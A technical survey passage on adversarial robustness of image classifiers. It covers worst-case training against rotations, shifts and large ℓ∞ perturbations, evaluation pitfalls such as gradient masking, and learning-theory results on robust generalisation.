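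GeoRobust found the most failures. It divides the range of transformations into boxes, tests them, and keeps subdividing the boxes that could still contain the worst case. Within ten rounds it narrowed the search to less than 20% of the original range. It is guaranteed to eventually find the worst case only if the position error changes at a limited rate as the image rotates. That condition fails if the detector suddenly switches to a different object.

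Yet gradient search works well in training. Yang and colleagues used five PGD steps from a random starting transformation, and compared the result on the grid with the result under PGD itself:

| CIFAR-10 training with gradient search | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
| With a squared ℓ2 penalty | 89.70% | 88.15% | 77.72% |

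Testing these networks only with PGD would overestimate their robust accuracy by 10 to 20 points. But the grid accuracy of 69.74% is close to the 71.17% for worst-of-10 and far above the 58.29% for random augmentation. With a KL penalty, gradient search reached 78.93%, higher than any version of worst-of-k.

Missing an error matters more when a search is used to evaluate a network than when it is used to train one. In evaluation, each missed error makes the network look more robust than it is. In training, the search runs again on the next pass from a new starting point and may find the error then, and the transformation it did find may still be more useful than a random one.

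This doesn't fully settle the matter, because PGD did no better than a random draw against an ordinary network. Gradients may become more useful as training proceeds, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Against Engstrom and colleagues' randomly augmented CIFAR-10 network, PGD reduced accuracy to 85.92%, compared with 90.92% for a random draw.

### Networks trained in an ℓ∞ ball

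Standard adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball does little for robustness to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had a grid accuracy of 6.02%, compared with 2.80% after ordinary training. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network's grid accuracy was 1.20%, far below the ordinary network's 26.02%. Shifts alone reduced the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network's accuracy to 34.13%, while the ordinary network kept 89.80%. Attacks that combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate reductions.

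*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) describes a fundamental trade-off between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts. In its CIFAR-10 tests, an ordinary network averaged 57.28% accuracy under a range of rotation and translation attacks, while a PGD-trained one averaged 18.94%. But these attacks follow the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack also made the ordinary CIFAR-10 network look more robust than the ℓ∞-trained one, with 62.69% accuracy compared with 33.24%, and their grid search reversed the order. At least part of the apparent trade-off on CIFAR-10 may therefore arise because gradients are easier to follow in an ℓ∞-trained network. The MNIST grid results are better evidence for a real conflict.

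Sun and colleagues found the opposite relationship for flow-based attacks, which move each pixel slightly and separately. PGD training raised average accuracy under these attacks from 9.34% to 72.29% on CIFAR-10. They also report that the loss surface becomes much smoother when one search combines flow with rotation and translation. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion about low-dimensional searches, because flow adds two parameters per pixel.

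### Building the symmetry into the network

An alternative to augmentation is to use a rotation-equivariant network, in which rotating the input rotates the internal features in the same way. Yang and colleagues tested one, G-ResNet44, on CIFAR-10. Its grid accuracy was 16.85% without rotated training pictures and 71.64% with random rotations. The second figure is roughly equal to the result for worst-of-10 on an ordinary network and lower than the result for a random draw with the consistency penalty. G-ResNet44 is equivariant to quarter turns, mirror images and shifts. The attacker's rotations stop at 30°, so the network's rotational symmetry doesn't cover any of them.

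They also trained a network to estimate the transformation so the system could undo it. Grid accuracy reached 84.31% when they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's angle and shifts, then transformed the original picture by the difference. A real defender has only the transformed picture. When they rotated and shifted that picture back, accuracy was 42.84%, largely because transforming it twice lost more of the image.

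Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the average share of transformations that fooled each network, using rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Equivariant designs reduced that share from 88.4% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.8% to 5.7% on ImageNet. On MNIST, one design reduced it from 6.2% to 3.4%, but another raised it to 20.5%. The CIFAR-10 figures are surprisingly high for an average, given that Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 81.95% of randomly shifted pictures even without the random crops normally used in training.

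Architecture and augmentation can work together. In Wang and colleagues' rotation tests, a rotation-equivariant network trained without rotated pictures averaged 38.5%, below the ordinary network's 45.4%. With worst-case augmentation and a penalty, it reached 73.8%, slightly above the ordinary network's 71.1% under the same training. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) describes augmentation as hard to outperform for rotation, scaling and shearing, and trains all the specialised networks in its comparison on augmented data.

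For shifts alone, changing the architecture now nearly solves the problem. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned an image transformer so that shifting the input hardly affects its final output. They tested ImageNet photographs under all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the original transformer, but only from 81.8% to 81.3% for the redesigned one. The redesigned transformer also did better than the others they tested when shifts moved part of the photograph out of view, as a moving camera would.

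The new design needs no search during training, but training it took 487 hours instead of 69, about the same sevenfold increase as with worst-of-10. Such designs can also help with only some transformations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that averaging features over the whole image makes a network much more robust to shifts but doesn't significantly help with rotation or scaling.

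## How large a set a network can be trained on

On MNIST, training made networks robust to nearly all the rotations and shifts the attacker was allowed. For perturbations in a norm ball, how far training can lower the worst-case loss depends on the ball's radius. If the radius is large enough, no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ limit is a radius of 0.5. Every value lies within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey picture one label, so it can be right only about pictures that have that label. Robust accuracy at this radius is therefore at most 10% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, and about 11% on MNIST.

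MNIST could in principle stay easy to classify up to that limit. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a classifier could undo any change smaller than 0.5 by rounding each pixel to the nearer value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) proves this for a simple model with two classes and binary pixels. In that model, the lowest possible robust error equals the lowest possible ordinary error below the limit and jumps to 50% at the limit.

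Other data have no such safe zone. Suppose the pictures in each of two classes scatter around a centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres are 4 apart in ℓ2. Shaeiri and colleagues' formula then gives a lowest possible robust error of Φ(ε − 2) at attack radius ε, where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. That is 2.3% with no attacker, 16% at a radius of 1, and 50% at a radius of 2, which is half the distance between the centres. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds a similar limit in a theoretical model of image transformers, where robust test error is large once the ℓ2 radius reaches the length of the signal that separates the classes.

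For a real dataset, the limit depends on which pictures are close together. If two pictures from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so any classifier must fail on at least one of them. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, use such conflicts to bound the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on a dataset, and compare that bound with the robust error that training achieves. Finding the best classifier means choosing which pictures to fail on, and Shaeiri and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows the full data distribution.

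### When a constant answer has the lowest loss

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove that for a linear classifier there is a radius beyond which the worst-case loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. The classifier then gives the same output for every picture. One input and one weight are enough to see why. Let the input be x = 1, with a correct label of "positive", and let the loss be ln(1 + e^(−wx)). The attacker can lower wx by ε|w|, so the worst-case loss is

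$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-w + \varepsilon |w|}\right)$$

| Weight w | No attacker | Radius 0.6 | Radius 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3.24 | 4.41 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

At a radius of 0.6, a positive weight still lowers the loss. At 1.2, the attacker can move the input from 1 to −0.2, and any nonzero weight does worse than random guessing.

As the radius grows, training slows down well before it fails. Just above w = 0, increasing the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5 without an attacker, but only 0.2 at a radius of 0.6. The theorem doesn't extend to deep networks, because their loss isn't convex, but their training usually starts from weights near zero too. Liu and colleagues found a similarly slow start on CIFAR-10. During the first 2,000 updates, networks trained at larger radii had smaller gradients, moved less from their starting weights and reduced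 their training error more slowly. At the end of training, however, the larger radii had the larger gradients. Their explanation is that a small change in the weights can abruptly change which input is the worst case, so the gradient keeps jumping instead of shrinking to zero.

Networks built from ReLU units can also get stuck permanently. A unit that outputs zero for every input is unaffected by perturbation, so adversarial training tends to favour such dead units. If all the units in one layer die, later layers receive no information about the image, earlier layers receive no gradient, and the network gives every image the same label. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks at large perturbation radii.

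### Starting from a smaller radius

Shaeiri and colleagues found that PGD training from random weights could not reduce the worst-case training loss at radii above about 0.35 on MNIST or about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. At 0.4 on MNIST, training still failed when they changed the weight initialisation, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings, used a larger network, or varied the batch size from 16 to 10,000 images. FGSM training appeared to succeed at 0.4, but only because of gradient masking.

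They then started from a network already trained with PGD at a smaller radius, and five more passes through the data at the larger radius were enough. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not help. They tested the results with 200 steps of PGD:

| MNIST training | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |

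| CIFAR-10 training | Ordinary accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

A ball of radius 0.3 lies inside the ball of radius 0.4 around the same picture, so every network that is robust at 0.4 is also robust at 0.3. Training at the smaller radius first therefore narrows the search without excluding any solution. Shaeiri and colleagues also measured the worst-case loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. The curve was convex at small radii but not at large ones when training started from random weights. It was nearly convex even at large radii when training started from the weights of a robust network, which makes the loss easier for gradient descent to reduce.

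The tables don't show that the two-stage method is necessary, because the comparison networks were trained only at the smaller radius. Liu and colleagues trained an MNIST network from random weights at a constant radius of 0.4 that reached 91.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD, so the stall at 0.4 must depend on details of the training. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD training at 16/255 did about as well without a first stage, although with a different network and attack.

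The gain on CIFAR-10 also came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 87% to 75%. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues retested the two-stage method against others in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), after tuning each for an ordinary accuracy of about 80%. The two-stage network had 17.81% accuracy under GAMA, a 100-step gradient attack, with perturbations of up to 16/255, and a PGD-trained network had 18.18%.

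### An accuracy of 80% where the maximum is 11%

Shaeiri and colleagues also applied their method to MNIST at a radius of 0.5. The network reached 80% accuracy under the PGD search used in training. Its true robust accuracy cannot be that high, because at this radius an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey.

The network passed most of the usual checks for a faulty test. FGSM did less damage than PGD, and ten random restarts or 2,000 steps of the training search made little difference. Attacks that did not use the network's gradients and 100 million random perturbations of each picture also failed. A smaller step size finally exposed the problem. With 1,000 steps of 0.01 instead of steps of 0.05, accuracy fell to 30%. Following the gradient itself instead of its sign lowered accuracy to between 14% and 20%, which is still above the true maximum.

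The training loss was also misleading. On a grey picture that could be any of ten digits, the lowest possible average cross-entropy loss is about ln 10, or 2.3, but the recorded training loss was 0.6. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained again with 200 steps of size 0.005, the loss rose to 1.2 and accuracy under that search was 30%, so even the stronger search missed much of the worst-case loss. They believe that with an accurate enough search, training at 0.5 would fail completely.

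PGD may have missed the grey picture partly because of where it lies. Turning a purely black and white digit grey moves every pixel by the full 0.5, so the grey picture is at a corner of the ball. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with exact calculations and found that PGD's success rate drops sharply when the nearest adversarial example is almost a full radius away. Training could therefore make a network look robust by pushing adversarial examples towards the edge of the ball without removing them.

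At 0.4, Shaeiri and colleagues could not lower their network's accuracy with any of these attacks, so its 90% accuracy is more credible. That figure may still be too high, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' constant-radius network at 0.4 from 91.4% to 80.4%.

### Raising the radius gradually

Shaeiri and colleagues extended the two-stage method to many small stages. On MNIST, they raised the radius from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, one per pass through the data, and obtained 91% accuracy at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, they tried several linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either weren't very robust or overfitted.

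Liu and colleagues had more success on CIFAR-10, though the gains at the usual radius were small. Their linear schedule raises the radius in equal steps until it reaches the target, and then holds it there. Their other schedule follows a cosine curve. This table gives accuracy under a 100-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Schedule | MNIST, radius 0.4 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 (ResNet-18) |
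|---|---|---|
| Constant | 84.8% | 42.7% |
| Cosine | 85.6% | 43.8% |
| Linear | 86.1% | 44.3% |

On MNIST, the rising schedules also worked over a wider range of learning rates. For another CIFAR-10 network, a VGG, the linear schedule raised ordinary accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

Addepalli and colleagues obtained better results at 16/255 with a method that keeps the radius at a quarter of its final value for the first quarter of training and then raises it steadily. At the larger radii, the method also relaxes the requirement that the label stay constant, since a perturbation that large may change the true label. Without that relaxation, the method gave 77.16% ordinary accuracy and 24.93% accuracy under GAMA at 16/255, compared with 64.93% and 26.73% for PGD training at a constant 16/255. Its ordinary accuracy was thus about 12 points higher and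 its robust accuracy about 2 points lower. These differences can't be attributed to the schedule alone, because the method also used a TRADES-style loss, averaged the weights and perturbed them during training.

Rising schedules are still used for certified training. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains a CIFAR-10 network on certified bounds, raising the radius from 0 to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes and then holding it constant.

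### Network size

Keeping the whole ball around each point on the correct side of a boundary may require a much more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. Mądry and colleagues found that small MNIST networks trained against PGD learned nothing meaningful, although networks of the same size could learn from unperturbed digits. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports the same failure under worst-case training for its three smallest MNIST networks, which had accuracies of about 95%, 97% and more than 99% after ordinary training. The largest of the three had only 4 and 8 filters in its two convolutional layers.

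A network whose training collapses may still be large enough to represent a robust classifier. The 2022 paper's modified form of adversarial training avoided the collapse at every size, except in one version for the smallest network. Liu and colleagues point out that other researchers have made small robust networks by removing parts of large ones. In those cases a good solution existed, but training at a constant radius from random weights would often fail to find it.

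*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that as PGD-trained networks grow, their robust accuracy on the MNIST training pictures levels off fairly soon, near 100%. On CIFAR-10 it was still rising at the largest size tested, so at least the smaller networks had not fitted the worst-case versions of their training pictures.

Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rises with network size, but slowly. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) measured 50.80% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a network with 36 million parameters and 52.91% for one with 186 million. Depth helped more than width. A 46-layer network beat a wider 28-layer one by 0.96 points, although both took about the same time to train. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues' method reached 22.05% under AutoAttack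 with a ResNet-18 and 26.57% with a much larger network.

Recent CIFAR-10 results show how quickly accuracy falls as the radius grows. The PGD figures below come from *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, and those for three one-step methods come from *SORA*.

| Radius | PGD training, at its best | N-FGSM | SORA | MultiGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 43.3% |
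| 12/255 | 38.7% | 37.5% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 29.2% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Apart from MultiGrad's collapse at 16/255, robust accuracy varies much less between methods than between radii. Ordinary accuracy also falls as the radius grows, from 79.1% to 61.2% for N-FGSM and from 79.9% to 67.7% for SORA. The results for one-step training use ten-step PGD as the attack, and AutoAttack would probably lower them, as it did for GradAlign.

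The 2025 paper on cross-class features suggests a reason for the decline. Some features help identify more than one class, as wheels do for cars and trucks. In a simple linear model with three classes, the paper proves that above a certain radius, training gives these shared features no weight, although using them would make the classifier more robust. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the paper's measure of reliance on shared features fell from 25.6 at 8/255 to 17.5 at 16/255.

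### Training at one radius and testing at another

A network trained at radius 8/255 keeps only part of its robustness when the attacker's radius doubles to 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at both radii and attacked each one at both. One method they used, friendly adversarial training (FAT), stops the inner search for a perturbation early and lets it run longer as training proceeds.

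| Method | Training radius | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

For PGD, the larger training radius raises robust accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers ordinary accuracy by 16 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2 points. FAT gets about two thirds of that gain and loses a little over half as much ordinary accuracy. TRADES does worse on every measure when trained at 16/255, even against attacks of that size, so a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness can't explain the result. The way it searches for perturbations may be part of the reason, because Addepalli and colleagues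 describe attacks that maximise KL divergence as weaker than those that maximise cross-entropy.

A much smaller increase in the training radius can help slightly. Gowal and colleagues trained networks at 1.1 and 1.2 times the test radius of 8/255, with and without 500,000 extra pictures:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 8/255, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy at 8/255, extra pictures |
|---|---|---|
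| 8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% |

The standard deviation between runs at 8/255 was about a quarter of a point, so the one-point gain without extra images is probably real, but the gain of about a third of a point with extra images could easily be chance. The comparison also slightly favours the larger radii, because Gowal and colleagues averaged ten runs at 8/255 but chose the better of two runs at each other radius. TRADES did not benefit from larger radii in the same way.

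A larger perturbation ball is harder to fit, so an easier fit can't explain the improvement. Gowal and colleagues suggest that working out when a larger training radius helps may be critical to understanding how robustness carries over to new images.

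## Whether robustness carries over to new inputs: the theory

A network that is robust on every training input may not be robust on new ones. For ordinary error, a classical theorem shows that low training error implies low error on new inputs, given enough training examples for the complexity of the classifier. The same statement is false for worst-case error, and the core of the counterexample uses only four classifiers.

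### Classes, sample sizes and proper learners

A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that a training method chooses from. For a neural network, the class has one classifier for every setting of the parameters. A simpler example is the class of thresholds on a line, where each classifier has its own threshold t and labels a number positive if it is at least t and negative otherwise.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Some thresholds label the number 3 positive and others label it negative, so the VC dimension of thresholds is at least 1. It is exactly 1 because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative.

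Sample complexity is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a chosen error with a chosen probability, whatever distribution the data come from. Suppose examples are positive when they lie at or above a true threshold, and a learner sets its own threshold at the smallest positive training example. Its error exceeds 1% only if no training example fell in the 1% of the distribution just above the true threshold. With 300 examples, the chance of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 300 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% probability.

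A proper learner must return a member of the class. Worst-case augmentation of a single network is proper because it returns another setting of the same parameters. An improper learner may return any classifier, such as a majority vote. For example, if each member of the class labels numbers positive inside one interval and negative elsewhere, a majority vote of the intervals 1–2, 5–6 and 1–6 is positive on 1–2 and 5–6 but negative in between, which no single interval can match.

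In ordinary learning, any class with a finite VC dimension has a proper learner, which picks a member of the class with the lowest training error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that for robust learning, some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper learner with a finite sample complexity, even when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Exactly minimising the worst-case training loss over such a class therefore has no finite sample complexity either.

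### Two points and four classifiers

Their construction starts with inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Take two such inputs, x₁ and x₂, and let "positive" be the correct label throughout both sets. Choose two altered versions of each input, p₁ and q₁ near x₁, and p₂ and q₂ near x₂. Each of four classifiers labels everything positive except the points listed here:

| Classifier | Points it labels negative | Robust at x₁? | Robust at x₂? |
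|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | yes | yes |
| B | p₁ | no | yes |
| C | p₂ | yes | no |
| D | q₁ and q₂ | no | no |

All four members of the class label x₁ and x₂ themselves correctly, so ordinary learning is trivial. The class has VC dimension 1. To label two points in every possible way, it would need one member that labels both negative and another that labels only the first negative. Only D labels two points negative, and every member gives those two the same label.

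Yet every combination of robust and non-robust appears in the table. Knowing that a classifier is robust at x₁ narrows the choice to A or C, only one of which is robust at x₂. The same construction works for any number of inputs, because each new classifier can have its own points to get wrong. Twenty inputs need about a million classifiers, and the VC dimension is still 1.

Montasser and colleagues defeat every proper learner by removing the classifiers that are robust on too many inputs. For example, they could start with 300 inputs and keep only the classifiers that fail on exactly 100 of them. The data come from 200 of the inputs, chosen at random, so exactly one remaining classifier is robust on all the data. A learner with 100 training examples can easily find a classifier with zero worst-case training error. But that classifier must fail on 100 of the other inputs, and the learner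 cannot tell which of those can appear in the data. On average, an attacker can fool the classifier on at least a quarter of new inputs.

More data would solve this case, since a learner that had seen all 200 inputs could choose the right classifier. But the full class contains a version of the construction for every size, so no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every distribution.

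### Letting several classifiers vote

Classifiers B, C and D each fail somewhere, but their majority vote is right everywhere because no two of them fail at the same point. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner based on voting succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their bound on the number of examples grows with the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with inputs and classifiers swapped. For a VC dimension of 10, the dual can be as high as 2,047.

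Two papers in 2026 removed that extra factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and shortly afterwards Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, an improper learner needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{\tau}$$

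where V is the VC dimension, τ the robust error we will accept, and δ the chance of missing that target. Up to a constant factor, ordinary learning needs the same number. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the ordinary rate for classes with no perfectly robust member.

Both methods train many classifiers on random selections of the data, each by exact minimisation of the worst-case training error, and let them vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each selection includes each example with probability one half. Their proof for the case with a perfectly robust classifier runs as follows:

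1. Hold out one training example, and suppose an attacker can fool the vote of the classifiers trained without it. Then a single altered version of that example fools at least half of them.
2. Any classifier trained with the example is right on that altered version, because exact minimisation makes it right on the whole perturbation set.
3. Suppose the attacker succeeds for q of the examples, and fix one successful alteration for each. A classifier that is wrong on r of these q points must have trained without all r examples, which is true of only one selection in 2^r.
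4. A small VC dimension limits how many different patterns of errors the class can produce on q points. If q were large, some pattern with at least q/5 errors would have to occur more often than step 3 allows.

Therefore, q is at most 60V. With a VC dimension of 1 and 6,000 examples, the attacker succeeds on at most 60 held-out examples, or 1%. The vote helps because the attacker must find one alteration that fools half the classifiers at once, rather than one that exploits the weak spots of a single classifier.

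The number of training runs needed can still grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Montasser shows that a number of runs proportional to the dual VC dimension is enough, and that some classes need that many. For some classes with a VC dimension of 10, a learner with fewer than 2,047 runs has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20%, however many examples it has. Many natural classes need far fewer runs. For linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension is about the same as the ordinary one.

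### How far this applies to neural networks

The counterexample depends on classifiers that are wrong only at isolated points, placed to mislead the learner. It does not show that real networks have errors of this kind, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any particular network architecture has the same gap between proper and improper learners. But their theorem shows that low worst-case training loss and a small VC dimension do not together guarantee robustness on new inputs, so any guarantee for adversarial training must also use some property of the networks, the data or the training algorithm.

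The positive theorems don't give a useful guarantee for networks either. The usual bounds on a network's VC dimension exceed its number of parameters, which can be tens of millions, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorems also assume exact minimisation, which PGD only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that having several adversarially trained networks vote might improve robustness on new inputs, but they did not test this.

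However, robust learning can be trivial even for a class with infinite VC dimension. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives the example of a perturbation set that contains every possible input. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can then be robust, so the learner only has to find the more common label.

Asking for slightly less robustness can also reduce the number of examples needed. Robey allows classifiers to be wrong on a small share of each perturbation set. For any share up to 30%, he gives a class that then needs only as many examples as ordinary learning. Full robustness on that class requires more examples by a factor that grows with the logarithm of one over the share, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. This fits the four-classifier example, where all the errors are at isolated points. But a gradient attack may find the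 few perturbations that the relaxed guarantee does not cover.

Another relaxation tests the learner at one radius but compares it with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius. This resembles training at a radius slightly above the test radius, which improved Gowal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 by about one point. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that a variant of worst-case minimisation works in this setting under extra geometric conditions. Without such conditions, proper learning can fail here too, even with a VC dimension of 1.

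### When the data make robustness expensive

The 2026 bounds must hold for the hardest possible data. For easier data, ordinary and robust learning can need very different numbers of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of inputs, where each input has d values. The inputs in each class scatter around a centre, with Gaussian noise of the same size in every value. The two centres are mirror images, with values of typical size 1, and the noise is so large that any single value carries little information about the class.

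One training example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner uses the example as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing the signs if the example came from the negative class. On a new input, most of the noise cancels across the many values. But an ℓ∞ attacker's changes all add up, as they did against the linear classifier with 3,072 weights, so every noisy weight adds to the damage. Averaging several examples makes the weights less noisy.

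Suppose there are 3,072 values, the centres' values are all +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 and the radius is 0.25. The errors are then approximately:

| Training examples averaged | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 42% |
| 2 | below 0.1% | 11% |
| 4 | below 0.1% | 0.6% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging reaches a robust error of 1% with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, for radii up to 0.25. Below a radius of d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.034 for 3,072 values, one example is enough. They also prove that every learning algorithm, proper or improper, does little better than guessing if it has fewer than about

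$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, up to a constant factor. At a fixed radius, the cost of robustness therefore grows almost as fast as √d, while ordinary learning still needs only one example. Doubling the radius multiplies both bounds by four.

The lower bound comes from the limit on what a learner can infer from n examples. With noise of standard deviation σ, its best estimate of each value of a centre has a typical size of about √n/σ when n is small compared with σ². If every estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract them all from an input, which removes all the information the learner has about the input's class. The largest of d estimates is bigger than a typical one by a factor of about √(2 ln d), which accounts for the logarithm in the bound. The attacker needs only one fixed perturbation for each class, whatever the classifier.

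This is compatible with the 2026 result that robustness requires no extra examples on the hardest data. On such data, a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can need thousands of examples even without an attacker. The Gaussian data are unusually easy for ordinary learning, so robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning does.

How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of noise. In a second model, every value is −1 or +1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and robust linear classifiers again need many more. But rounding each value to −1 or +1 undoes small changes, so a classifier that rounds first can learn to be robust from a single example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST than on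 other datasets.

### Smaller and more structured sets

If each perturbation set has at most k members, exact worst-case minimisation is guaranteed to carry robustness over to new inputs, given enough examples. Montasser cites an earlier upper bound on the number needed, which is proportional to the VC dimension times log k, apart from smaller factors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's construction implies that proper learners sometimes need a factor of log k.

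Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 775 rotations and shifts, and the natural logarithm of 775 is about 6.7. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, with a logarithm of about 8,700. The guarantee for the norm ball is therefore about 1,300 times weaker. Neither figure predicts how many pictures a network needs, but the comparison is a reason to expect that robustness to a short list of transformations carries over to new inputs more easily.

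The theory is also more favourable when the attacker must choose one transformation for the whole dataset. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, prove that minimising the highest training error any single transformation causes then gives a classifier that is nearly as good as possible on new data. A transformation followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so standard learning theory applies to the class of all such combinations. The number of training examples needed depends on that class's VC dimension.

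For some networks, the larger class is no more complex than the original. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies two input values by the weights 3 and 1, and the transformation swaps the values. Swapping the values and then applying the classifier is equivalent to using a linear classifier with weights 1 and 3, which was already in the original class. Montasser, Shao and Abbe prove that the VC dimension never rises if the transformations are linear and the network starts with a linear layer. Rotations and shifts of an image are linear in its pixel values.

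The paper includes convolutional networks among its examples, but its proof allows the first layer to use any weights. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere, and a rotation followed by a convolution need not be another convolution of that kind, so the result does not clearly cover networks with a convolutional first layer. It also does not cover an attacker who chooses a separate rotation for each picture. Without the linear-layer condition, even the shared problem can be hard, since for some classes of VC dimension 1 every proper learner needs arbitrarily many examples.

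In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) study plain augmentation, in which a learner adds every transformed copy of each training input and fits them all. They measure ordinary error on new inputs, for data whose true labels don't change under the transformations. They prove that augmentation can greatly reduce the number of examples needed but is not always the best method.

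In a small version of the example, the inputs are the numbers 1 to 4 and −1 to −4, and changing a number's sign never changes its true label. Every classifier in the class labels exactly two of the numbers 1 to 4 positive and all the negative numbers negative. Suppose the data contain only 1 and 2, and the true classifier labels 3 and 4 positive. A learner that has seen only 1 and its mirror image −1 knows that 1 is labeled negative, so it must choose two of the numbers 2, 3 and 4 to label positive. Two of the three choices include 2, which should be labeled negative.

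An improper learner can also apply the symmetry to the new input. Every classifier in the class labels −2 negative, and 2 has the same true label as −2, so the learner can label 2 correctly without any training data. In the general version, the number of examples augmentation needs grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

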